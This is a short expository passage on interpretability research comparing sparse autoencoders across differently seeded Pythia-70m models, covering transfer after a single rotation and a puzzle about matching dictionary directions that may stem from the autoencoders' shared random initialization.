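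*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random start. An autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another version's activations less accurately than a constant average would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its original model. The models seem to have similar features in rotated coordinates. This fits Theus and colleagues' finding that rotation was the missing step in aligning transformers.

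Another of McCann's results is harder to explain. Even without applying the rotation, 98 percent of the dictionary directions had a match in the other model's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches had an average cosine above 0.9. But McCann also found that the rotations between models looked uniformly random, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave even the best match among 16,000 directions with a cosine of only about 0.2.

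The directions may match because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and moved little during training. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random start score almost as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones. If so, the matching directions would come from the autoencoders rather than from the language models.
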